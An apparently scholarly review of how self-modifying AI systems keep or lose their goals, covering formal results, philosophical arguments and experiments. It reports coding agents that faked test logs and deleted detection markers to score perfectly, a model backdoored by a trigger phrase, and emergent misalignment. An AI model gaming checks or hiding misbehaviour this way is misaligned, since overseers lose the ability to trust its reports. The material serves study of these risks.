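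Demski and Garrabrant use the term "Vingean reflection" for an agent's trust that its future self will apply its intelligence to the agent's present goals, even though the agent cannot predict what that future self will do. The results they review cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any action above some threshold. Standard probability theory does not help much either, because it assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and so could never be unsure what a smarter version of itself would work out.

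Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, removes that assumption. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a market in which simple programs trade bets on these statements, and the prices serve as the probabilities. The prices can be wrong, but no efficient trading program can exploit them for unlimited profit. Löb's theorem is about proof and does not carry over to this kind of reasoning, and a logical inductor can learn to trust its own later beliefs.

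That is an account of belief, but a self-modifying agent also has to decide what to do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some first results for agents that maximize expected utility. These agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. In one version, the agent chooses its response to every possible situation in a single calculation. It then has no reason to modify itself, but only because it leaves no later decisions that it would need to trust.

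Another version of the agent decides one situation at a time, as a real system would. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent also never strictly prefers to modify itself. It needs to know only the rule by which it will decide later, not what it will do, so the result is consistent with Vinge's principle. But the proof relies on strong assumptions. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one situation and cannot set off further modifications. The agent's rewards must depend on what it does and not on how it thinks, which again excludes cases where others inspect its goals and bargain over them. The agent must also value its future choices at least as highly as if it already knew what they were. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and acknowledge that it almost violates Vinge's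 principle.

They hope that logical induction will eventually supply a more realistic version, but so far it doesn't support a suitable form of the decision theory. One difficulty is that an agent that acts on the commitments it would have made at the start would be relying on a logical inductor's early beliefs, which can be almost anything.

### Rice's theorem and a universal goal-checker

No program can read every other program and always report correctly whether it pursues a given goal, so self-modifying systems cannot rely on one universal checker to test their successors. This follows from a theorem Henry Rice proved in 1953. The theorem rules out a universal checker for any property that some programs have and others lack, if the property depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written.

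A short example shows why. Suppose that `keeps_goal` is a perfect checker for the goal of growing tomatoes, and consider this successor:

```
def successor():
    if keeps_goal(successor):
        grow_weeds()
    else:
        grow_tomatoes()
```

The successor grows weeds if the checker approves it and tomatoes if the checker rejects it, so either answer is wrong. If the checker never answers, it has failed to check the successor.

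Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply this reasoning to the automated gates that decide whether an AI agent may update itself. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. This holds even if the gate can use randomness and may be wrong up to a third of the time. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to find an update that the gate misjudges, but such an update still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person.

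However, Rice's theorem concerns a checker that has to be right about every program. An agent only has to be right about the successor it chooses, and it can choose one that is easy to analyse. For example, if a `grow_tomatoes` routine is reliable, it is easy to prove that a program running it in an endless loop will keep growing tomatoes. A system can also reject any update that arrives without a valid proof, as the Gödel machine does. If its axioms are true, such a system will never approve a bad successor, although Moser and colleagues show that it will miss infinitely many good ones. Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem depends on infinite ranges of inputs, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime.

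A gate can also avoid the theorem by testing each candidate under a time limit, but the test then measures only what happens within that limit. Moser and colleagues construct an example in which every update raises the test score and lowers true performance. For example, a program might solve ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. The first update makes it fast at one task but causes it to fail another, so it scores 1 and solves only nine. The gate approves five such updates because each raises the score, and the program ends up scoring 5 and solving only five tasks. Occasional tests with a longer limit would have exposed the loss.

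### Statistical tests and computer-checked proofs

Existing self-improving systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine test their rewrites instead of proving that they work. Tests are noisy, so a system that keeps every change with a higher score will keep some that scored higher by chance. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test and limit the total risk of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. If the limit is 5%, the first test might be allowed a 2.5% risk, the second 0.83%, the third 0.42%, and so on, so that the sum never exceeds 5%. Each test compares the old and new versions on freshly drawn examples, and the system switches to the new version only if the evidence is strong enough to meet that test's risk limit.

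Wu and colleagues tried this on a program that adjusted its own settings for computing integrals. They used two test setups. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs in the first, a quick check on eight examples accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. The full procedure accepted none, but used about nine times as many evaluations. In the second setup, the quick check made no mistakes either, so the extra evaluations had no benefit.

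Each test has a smaller share of the allowance than the one before, so the system requires increasingly strong evidence. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of evidence from any one test has a fixed limit, the system can be expected to accept only a finite number of changes. Similarly, in the chain of weakening axioms, the ability to approve successors runs out.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, set a less demanding standard. They limit the expected share of accepted updates that cause an unacceptable loss, rather than the chance of accepting even one such update. Their agents revised their own prompts, memory and tools, but not the underlying language model. When an agent kept every update with a higher score, on average 45.59% of accepted updates made it worse. With Gao and colleagues' test, 2.78% did.

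These methods help a system check its successor against a score, but somebody still has to choose a score that captures the goal. Gao and colleagues measured success at answering questions and writing code, which reveals little about what an agent would do with more power or less supervision. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method "cannot repair a misspecified objective". Their method also requires that the system cannot rewrite the evaluator, so it covers only self-modification that does not change how success is measured.

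Computer-checked proofs leave the same gap. Moser and colleagues provide versions of their main theorems for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Lean can confirm that the theorems follow from the definitions, but not that the definition of "improvement" matches what anyone wants from an AI system. AI systems that write such proofs could greatly reduce the computation needed for the Gödel machine's search, but someone would still have to write down the statement to prove. This is feasible for "the successor makes only legal chess moves", but nobody knows how to turn "the successor wants healthy tomatoes, not just its owner's approval" into a statement about billions of weights.

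### Whether an AI would decline to improve itself

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a system that can't check a successor's goals may have reason not to build one. People worry that an AI more capable than they are would pursue goals that conflict with theirs. An AI considering a more capable successor faces the same risk. Salib writes of AI "fearing" its successors, but he means only that it would act as if it feared them.

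Salib gives two reasons why an AI may fail to pass on its goal by copying it into a successor. First, the goal may refer to the AI itself. If a system wants to maximize the paperclips that it makes, a copy will want to maximize the paperclips that the copy makes, and the two will compete for metal. Second, a trained system may not pursue its training objective. An AI rewarded for making paperclips might have come to value bending metal. If it trains a successor on the same objective, the successor might come to value casting metal instead, because casting is more efficient. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original AI never cared about paperclips as such. To pass on its real goal, it would first have to find that goal among its own weights, which human researchers can't yet do.

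Salib concludes that what an AI does depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor. If it can align successors first, it can improve itself without pausing. Salib thinks this order is unlikely because a capable AI with the right goals is only one of many possible capable AIs, so it should be harder to build than just any capable AI. Recognizing the risk should be the easiest of the three, since most people can follow the argument for it. An AI of roughly human ability would therefore recognize the risk before it could align a successor, and Salib predicts that AI progress would level off for a time if the decision were left to AI systems.

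One reply is that many improvements carry little risk to an agent's goals, such as buying faster processors, adding a calculator, or making copies that shut down after finishing a task. Salib answers that a large increase in speed alone might change a system's priorities, and that copies can become rivals. This argument is more convincing for drastic changes than for modest ones. An agent could make modest changes one at a time and keep a backup, although a version whose goals had shifted might not want to restore it.

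The argument also depends on how much the agent stands to gain. Suppose the greenhouse manager harvests 100 kg a season, and a successor would harvest 1,000 kg if it shared the manager's goal and nothing if it didn't. A manager that maximizes its expected harvest should build the successor if the chance of a shared goal is above 10%. If it only wants to fill an order for 100 kg, and can already do so, it has no reason to take the risk. So whether an agent would risk building a successor depends on its goal as well as on how well it can align one.

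Competition could push an agent to risk building a successor even if it would rather wait, because someone else may build a more capable system anyway. Salib suggests that AI systems could agree to hold back more easily than people can, since they could show one another their code. But if their goals are hidden in their weights, reading the code would not reveal whether a partner meant to keep the agreement, so they would find it hard to trust one another for the same reason they find it hard to trust a successor.

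Models already do much of the work on their successors. This is weak evidence against Salib's prediction, because the prediction was about what would happen if AI systems made the decision, and people still decide whether to build the next model. A model would also have a reason to object only if it judged the future by its present goals and cared about more than finishing its current task.

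## How goals can change through error and reflection

Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that always picks the best available action will keep serving its original goal, however often it rewrites itself. This guarantee doesn't cover real systems, because they make mistakes. Many also lack a precise goal to preserve and may have to work out their goals as they go along.

### Errors of choice and errors of knowledge

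In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) made the agent in the same mathematical model slightly imperfect and found that the effect depends on the kind of imperfection.

A careless agent knows its goal and its world perfectly, but sometimes chooses an action slightly worse than the best one. At the start, its plan for the whole future has an expected value at most ε below the best possible. A misinformed agent always chooses the best action according to its utility function, but that function is wrong by up to ε at each step.

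For the careless agent, the expected future value that it may be losing by step t is at most

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

As before, γ is the discount factor and each step scores between 0 and 1, so the most value that can be lost is 1/(1 − γ).

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. At the start, it multiplies the value of anything that happens at step t by γ^(t−1). Suppose the version in charge at step t will waste δ of the value still available then. Discounted to the first step, that loss is only γ^(t−1)δ. The first version tolerates any loss up to ε, so it may accept this one if γ^(t−1)δ ≤ ε. This means δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), a limit that increases with t.

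With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the total value available is 10, and the worst cases are as follows.

| Step | Possible loss, careless agent | Possible loss, wrong utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 23 | about 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 45 | about 1 | 0.2 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) | 0.2 |

A greenhouse manager could reach this limit by tending its tomatoes perfectly for 66 steps, then switching to a version that neglects them forever. At the first step, the discounted loss is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or a little under 0.01, which is within the manager's tolerance. At step 67, the loss is the full 10. A manager that could not modify itself, and whose choices always stayed within 0.01 of the best, would never lose more than 0.01. Self-modification allows the larger loss because a version that meets this standard can replace itself with one that doesn't.

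Rare events can have a similar effect much sooner. If an observation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring at the first step, the manager can adopt a policy that fails completely after that observation. The loss from that failure would be 9, but the expected loss is only 0.009.

The misinformed agent's losses don't grow in this way. Suppose the manager overrates one watering schedule by 0.01 and underrates another by 0.01. It may then choose a schedule that is 0.02 worse per step, for a total loss of 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. But it has no reason to adopt a successor that judges schedules differently, so it keeps making the same mistake and the loss never exceeds 0.2. Errors of 0.01 in its beliefs about what will happen next can cause larger losses, up to almost 2, but that limit doesn't rise over time either.

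Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that many careless agents would do better. An agent that knew it was prone to error might also be more reluctant to rewrite itself, but they leave that question open. Their model excludes outside correction. If people restored the manager to its original standard every 20 steps, the loss would be at most about 0.07 by the same formula.

The first version has lost almost nothing by its own measure, because it gives step 67 very little weight. The loss matters to people who do care about step 67, and who may have given the agent a discount factor only to make its planning manageable. They can trust the agent further ahead when the discount factor, γ, is closer to 1, because the possible loss takes about 229 steps to grow tenfold when γ is 0.99, but only about 22 when γ is 0.9.

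Carelessness therefore makes an agent's long-term behaviour hard to predict, even for someone who knows exactly what it originally wanted. The formula limits how much value the agent may lose, but it can't be used to predict what the agent will do instead. If the errors are random, nobody can predict each one, but someone who knew their usual size and frequency could estimate how quickly the agent is likely to depart from its original goals.

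### Judging preferences by other preferences

A system with no fixed utility function can change its goals without making a mistake. It might have conflicting preferences and settle the conflict by thinking about which ones to keep.

Some people hope that this kind of reflection would lead AI systems towards human values. A capable system could see that its goals differed from what its developers had intended, and repair them like any other flaw. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that such a system, like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, would judge any change by the preferences it already has, so if those preferences start out alien, they will probably stay that way.

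One example is an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. If it keeps making overconfident predictions about biology experiments, it will want to fix the problem, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. But when it examines its desire for giant cheesecakes, it finds that the desire leads to more of them, which is what it wants. The AI would therefore see only its overconfidence as a defect, though a person might see the desire as one too.

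Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a system which modifies itself for long enough will reach a "reflective equilibrium", in which its core preferences barely change any more. Small differences early on could lead to very different equilibria. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their adult philosophy to a particular thought they had one day when they were about six. These people doubt that they would otherwise have had the same thought later, or that it would have had the same effect.

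A toy model shows how such differences can grow. Suppose the greenhouse manager cares about the size of its harvest and the flavour of its tomatoes, but has no settled way of weighing them. Whenever the two conflict, it rewrites itself to favour the one it already prefers more strongly, doubling the distance of its weights from 50%. A manager that starts with 51% of the weight on size moves to 52%, then 54%, 58%, 66%, 82% and 100%. A manager that starts at 49% ends up caring only about flavour. An observer who can measure the starting weights only to within five points cannot predict which of these will happen.

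But the outcome depends on the manager's rule for settling conflicts. If it compromised after each conflict by halving its distance from an even split, both managers would end up close to 50%, and the observer could predict that without measuring the weights. If the manager instead had a consistent utility function that gave size 51% of the weight, it would have reason to keep the weights as they were. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that small differences can lead to very different values, but whether they do depends on how the system reflects.

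Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to reflect in strange ways, partly because people do. Someone who drives to the same shop a hundred times may grow fond of the route and miss it after moving away, so a means has become something of an end. People have also come to care about the victims of slavery after years of indifference, and have changed their principles after watching a film. Decision theory can treat some such changes as learning. For example, a person who finds that she dislikes most brands of orange juice may have discovered what her utility function was all along. But Yudkowsky and Soares think that human reflection is messier than that, and that AI systems will have complications of their own.

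The manager's goals are still predictable in principle, because they follow from its starting weights, its rule and the conflicts it encounters. But the manager may be no better than anyone else at predicting which goals it will end up with before it has done the thinking. Developers could run many copies of a system and see which values they settle on. If the copies all reached the same values, that would be good evidence that the original would too, but if they reached different ones, developers would learn only how likely each outcome was.

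### When the concepts behind a goal are replaced

Reflection can also change what a system believes the world is made of. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world, and its goal may refer to them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) describes what happens when an agent replaces its ontology and its old goal no longer has a clear meaning.

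Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a greenhouse at 20°C, and its code defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model. It still has its old utility function but can't apply it to its new model of the world, so it has to translate the goal before it can make any plans.

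De Blanc tested one way of doing this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and has the goal of being in the cell at the right end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's method matches the new cells to the old ones so that the four-cell and five-cell models behave as similarly as possible, both in what happens when the agent moves and in what it sees.

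The method matched the two ends correctly, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right end. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third cells, which did not affect the agent's goal. But if the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same translation would have given a value of 1 to the new second cell and about 0.5 to the middle cell. The agent would then also have wanted, about half as strongly, to stand in a cell it had not known existed.

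De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it works only for small models with a finite number of states. The search for the best match gave different answers depending on where it started, and de Blanc reported the best of ten runs. Two agents with the same goal and the same new theory could therefore translate the goal differently.

Some goals may have no equivalent in an AI's improved understanding of the world. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines an AI whose goal is to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It first encourages compassion and church attendance, but then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that souls don't exist.

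What the AI would do next depends on its design. It might regard every outcome as equally good, and so have no reason to do anything. If it still gave a tiny probability to the existence of souls, it might go on encouraging church attendance, because nothing else it did could matter by its own standards. Or its designers might have given it a fallback goal, such as making people more compassionate.

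Tegmark sees a general conflict here between improving a model of the world and keeping the same goals, both of which an agent has instrumental reasons to do. Goals stated in purely physical terms, such as energy or entropy, should stay well defined as a system learns more, but nobody has found one that people would want a powerful AI to pursue. "Make human life more meaningful" is a more attractive goal, but an AI might eventually conclude that the phrase has no definite meaning.

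Most everyday goals are probably safer than the goal about souls, because a new theory has to account for the same observations as the old one. Quantum physics, for example, has not changed what people want from a thermostat. The danger is greater when a goal depends on concepts nobody understands well, or when the old concept and its nearest replacement would lead to different actions in an unfamiliar situation.

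Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own sensor readings, which it will still have whatever theory it adopts. But then the agent has a reason to tamper with its sensors, just as the chess player had a reason to tamper with the program that sent its reward. De Blanc would prefer that, before the agent starts running, designers give it a rule for translating its goal into every ontology it might adopt. They would then have to anticipate what those ontologies might be.

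Ontological crises come closer than error or ordinary reflection to making goals unpredictable in principle. An agent can't determine which of several new goals counts as its old one just from its desire to keep that goal. An observer could predict the new goal from the agent's translation rule and its future theory of the world, but anyone who knew that theory in advance would already have made the discovery behind it. Until someone makes that discovery, neither people nor the agent can predict the new goal, except where the old goal would survive under any plausible theory.

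### Häggström's objections to the standard theory

*Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) includes Tegmark's problem among four reasons to doubt the standard theory of AI goals. That theory combines Bostrom's orthogonality thesis with the claim that almost any final goal gives an agent the same few instrumental goals, including preserving its final goal.

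Another of the four involves goals that refer to the system itself. An extremely intelligent system whose only goal was to be unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long, so some combinations of intelligence and goals are unstable. This is an exception to the orthogonality thesis, but a narrow one, since few people would build such a system.

Häggström's broader objection is that the theory assumes an agent has final goals and can tell them apart from its instrumental ones, which people often can't do. In *Haggstrom on AI Motivations and Risk*, a 2019 interview on the Philosophical Disquisitions podcast, he also discussed agents with incoherent goals. If an AI has no coherent goal, we can't use the argument for goal preservation to predict which of its preferences will survive.

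Tegmark observes that children often abandon their goals as they grow more intelligent, and he sees no evidence that this stops beyond some level of intelligence. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, however, Häggström (2021) attributes such changes, much as Bostrom does, to people's poor insight into their own values, which also makes them easy for others to influence. A machine that knew its own goals exactly might be far more single-minded. On that view, a forecaster should consider both how intelligent a system is and how well it understands its own goals.

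The remaining objection is that there may be objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent system would come to follow. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a superintelligent system would be better than people at ethical reasoning, and so would see that it shouldn't kill everyone to make paperclips. Häggström replies that the system could understand the ethical argument without caring about it. It would still compare goals by how many paperclips they lead to.

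The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent system couldn't rise above this narrow standard. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal could never have been simply to make paperclips. It must have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up. Häggström later conceded that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a system can have a stable final goal of the simple kind. The answer also offers little help with forecasting, because two systems might behave identically while they make paperclips, and observers would learn which had the more complicated goal only when one stopped.

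Morality would change the system's goal only if three disputed claims were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Häggström calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. If it did, a superintelligent system's goals would be easier to predict, at least for someone who knew the moral truth, but they wouldn't necessarily be good for people. If the truth were that only the total amount of pleasure matters, the system might replace human beings with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

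Even without moral insight, a paperclip maximizer might change its goal in a bargain. In Häggström's example, it meets a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems and can read the maximizer's source code. The powerful AI offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximizer adopts its goal, and threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it can find if the maximizer refuses. The maximizer would agree under either of the two classical decision theories. It apparently would refuse under functional decision theory, a newer approach designed partly to make agents immune to blackmail. So a forecaster might have to know how a system makes decisions as well as what its goal is.

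Häggström, building on comments by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, proposes viewing a system's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path could come to rest almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order holds, it can come to rest in only one place, and it might also never come to rest. Between these extremes, there might be a limited number of resting places, each of which attracts the paths that start near it. The greenhouse manager that doubles its distance from an even split has two such places, caring only about size and caring only about flavour. Miller and colleagues suggest that fierce competition might push AI systems towards nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing other agents.

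If a system can settle on only a few stable sets of goals, developers could start it close enough to a good one instead of having to get its goals exactly right. An observer could also list the possible outcomes without being able to follow every step toward them. But nobody has identified these stable sets for any real system, and Häggström considers all four of his objections "far from conclusive". He offers them as reasons for caution about a theory that he still regards as the only one available for predicting a superintelligent system's motivations.

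### Goals that change within limits

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2024) thinks that developers should plan for goals to change. Like Omohundro, he doubts that any barrier to self-modification would hold, and he adds that a system might persuade people to remove it. He also thinks human values are too ambiguous and changeable to copy into a machine once and for all. He proposes giving the system a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change.

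One version aims for stability. Let G(t) be the system's goals at time t, and let d measure how different two sets of goals are. The metagoal tells the system to make each change to its goals smaller than the last by at least a fixed factor c, which is less than 1:

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t − N)).

N is the time between comparisons. If c is 0.5 and the first change moves the goals by 8 units, the next must be smaller than 4, the one after that smaller than 2, and so on. The changes add up to less than 8/(1 − 0.5) = 16 units. With c at 0.9, the limit is 80 units. The system's goals would settle, but perhaps far from where they started.

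A real system would not settle completely, because new experiences would keep disturbing it. Goertzel compares it to a damped spring under constant random kicks, which never stops moving but moves only slightly. However, small movements can add up. If each revision moved the goals by 0.1 units, 1,000 revisions could move them 100 units if every revision went in the same direction, or about 3 units if the directions were random. Under the metagoal, the system compares each version only with the one before, so the metagoal gives it no reason to return to its original goals.

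Goertzel answers that the metagoal would make the whole system a contraction on average, meaning that any two starting states would become more alike over time. The system would then approach a single stable pattern of behaviour and stop drifting. But a contraction approaches the same pattern from every starting point. If the argument worked in full, the goals developers chose at the beginning would have no lasting effect, even though people want goal stability so that those goals last.

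His other version, "moderated goal evolution", lets goals keep changing at a limited pace. The system estimates how much its goals could plausibly vary over a given period and steers that amount towards a target. This may be easier than keeping the goals fixed if the world changes so much that the old ones no longer make sense. Goertzel also suggests combining the two versions, so that a system lets its goals evolve when that is safe and holds them steady when it is too uncertain.

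He presents the mathematics as a sketch and lists several ways it could fail. The system might put too little effort into the metagoal, or a rare shock might change its goals suddenly. Its later versions might gradually work around the metagoal. The measure of distance between goals might also miss differences that matter. "Give the owner what she asks for" and "give the owner what she would approve of" look similar, but a manager that could manipulate its owner's approval might act very differently under the second goal.

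If a metagoal worked, it would make a system's next version much easier to predict from its current one. It would help less with the distant future, since goals that change by up to one unit a year can still change by 100 units in a century. Goertzel had reached a similar conclusion in 2020 on his blog, Multiverse According to Ben, where he considered a system whose goal includes improving that goal while keeping to its original spirit. He compared the sequence of goals to successive drawings of the Koch snowflake, a fractal whose outline changes visibly over the first few steps and hardly at all by the hundredth. A system far along in the sequence might be confident that its successors would share its goals. But Goertzel knew of no reason to expect that goals like ours, at the start of the sequence, would remain intact through the early revisions, when the changes are largest.

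## What happens to the values of AI systems that are revised by AI

Researchers have begun to test what happens when AI systems revise themselves or other models. Most of the experiments measure behaviour, which can change without any change in goals. An AI that manages a greenhouse may start watering at night because it has learned that less water evaporates then. If it also began lying to its owner about the accounts, a change in goals would be a more likely explanation, because better watering doesn't require lying. A change that appears in many unrelated situations is therefore stronger evidence that goals have changed than one confined to the task the revision was meant to improve.

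### Program code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that rewrites its own program. Schmidhuber's machine had to prove that a rewrite would help, but this one only has to try the rewrite and see. It starts as a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files, and then repeats four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scores raise an agent's chance of selection and existing children lower it, but no agent's chance is ever zero.
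2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, then more if it does well.
4. If the new agent still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent fixes problems in existing software, and in Polyglot, it writes programs in several languages. They also tested the best agents with other language models, and tested each agent on the benchmark it had not evolved on.

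| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with the model o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The gains came from better tools and working habits. For example, the agents learned to replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. When the original agent did all the rewriting, progress soon levelled off. When the system kept only its latest working version, one bad rewrite made later improvements harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, so keeping weak agents helped. But keeping them also means that a harmful side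 effect could pass down a line of agents without ever having raised a score.

Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour, and most of the rewrites concerned coding. This is little evidence about values, because the experiment didn't change the model's weights and scored only coding ability. The agents also couldn't change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the same loop could make misalignment worse with each generation.

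In a side experiment, an agent improved its score without doing the task. According to Sakana AI, a company that took part in the project, some agents had claimed to have run tests that they never ran, and had written fake logs of the results. The researchers had the system try to reduce this, using markers in the logs to detect false claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which it had been told to leave alone. The researchers caught it because the archive records every change.

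The loop would favour this rewrite whatever the reason for it. If a model accidentally broke the detector while tidying the logging code, the new agent would get the same perfect score and the same advantage when parents are chosen. So although this looks like an agent that wanted a high score more than it wanted to be truthful, the case shows only that selection by test score can produce cheating, not that any agent had cheating as a goal.

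Other systems let agents change more of the process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes *Gödel Agent* and *Hyperagents*, which make the procedure for modifying the agent editable too. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers two more. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on clades, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task, which leaves less time for anyone to review a change before it takes effect. Even an agent that can edit how it makes changes can't redefine success unless it can also edit the tests, in which case a high score is weak evidence of the quality of its work.

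### Memory, tools and workflows

An agent can also change by learning from its own experience, without anyone rewriting its program. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how this can make an agent less safe. They called this "misevolution" and looked at changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it carries out the steps of a job).

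In one experiment, a coding agent built up a memory of how it had solved earlier tasks. It refused about 99% of harmful coding requests before it had this memory and about 54% afterwards. The memory held no instruction to be less careful. Having a record full of completed tasks seems to have led the agent to treat completing the next one as the right thing to do.

In another of their examples, a customer service agent notices from its records that refunds go with high ratings, and starts to offer refunds to customers who haven't asked for them. If the agent was always trying to get high ratings, its goal may be the same and only its belief about how to achieve it has changed. If it was trying to help customers within company policy, it has started to pursue a substitute. The refunds look the same in both cases, but an observer could distinguish them by telling the agent that a customer will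 leave a high rating whatever happens, and seeing whether it still offers a refund.

Tools can cause harm when an agent reuses them in a new setting. For example, an AI that manages a greenhouse might write a tool that publishes its harvest figures online, then use the same tool to send the owner's bank statements to her accountant, which would make the statements public. The AI would be as willing to protect her privacy as before, but it would no longer be checking what the tool does.

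Since the weights stay the same in these cases, deleting the memory or the tool should largely restore the old behaviour. These changes are therefore easier to reverse than a change in the model itself. But the system people use includes its memory, and an agent that keeps its memory for years may act on the substitute goal for just as long.

An agent can also lose track of its goal within a single task. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when a task takes thousands of steps. The model reads a growing record of tool results, error messages and partial work, and the original request becomes a smaller and smaller part of that record. The agent then tends to do whatever fits the recent entries. Someone who asked for a faster program might get one that passes every test but is no faster, because the last few hundred entries were all about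 failing tests.

Wang and colleagues draw on cybernetics, the science of control and communication. A thermostat measures the gap between the actual temperature and its setting, then acts to close it. They propose that agents do the same with goals. A fast loop would repeat the original request at intervals and check that the work still serves it. A slow loop would revise the goal only after the fast loop had failed repeatedly, and might ask a person first. They argue that if one loop did both jobs, the agent would become either too rigid or free to drift.

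This is a design proposal, not an experimental result, but it identifies a weakness in agents that write their own notes. If an agent has drifted from its original request by the end of a session and writes its current aim into its notes, it will treat that aim as the original request in the next session. Repeating the request at intervals would then hold the agent to the wrong goal. The simplest protection is to keep the first request somewhere the agent can read but not edit.

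### Weights

The strongest evidence that a narrow revision can change something like values comes from retraining. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. When they then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave people, while the original model gave none.

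Two further tests help show what the model had learned. In one, Betley and colleagues kept the same flawed code but had the user in each example request it for a computer security class. Models trained on these examples did not become misaligned, so the flawed code alone was not the cause. The misalignment apparently came from what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it. In the other test, the assistant in the training examples wrote flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model was misaligned only when the phrase was present, so someone who didn't know the phrase could have tested the model and found nothing wrong.

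OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers an explanation, based on comparing patterns of activity inside a model before and after this kind of training. One pattern that grew stronger was normally most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. The model had presumably learned to represent many kinds of character from its original training text, and flawed code written in secret fits some of them far better than others. Training the misaligned model on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

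In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why training a model to write bad code would change its whole character instead of just teaching it to write bad code. They trained models that gave bad advice in only one field, but they had to penalize changes in behaviour elsewhere to do it. General misalignment fitted the training examples with a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment did, and it was more stable. This suggests that "give bad advice" is simpler for a model to learn than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else".

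These results concern goals more directly than the ones about code and memory, because the change extended to situations that the training examples never mentioned. However, the model still answered most of the questions normally. An agent with a stable new goal would be more consistent unless it were hiding the goal, which seems unlikely here because some of the model's answers openly expressed a wish to enslave people. Training probably made the model more likely to act as a certain kind of character instead, and that character may have its own goals while the model is playing it.

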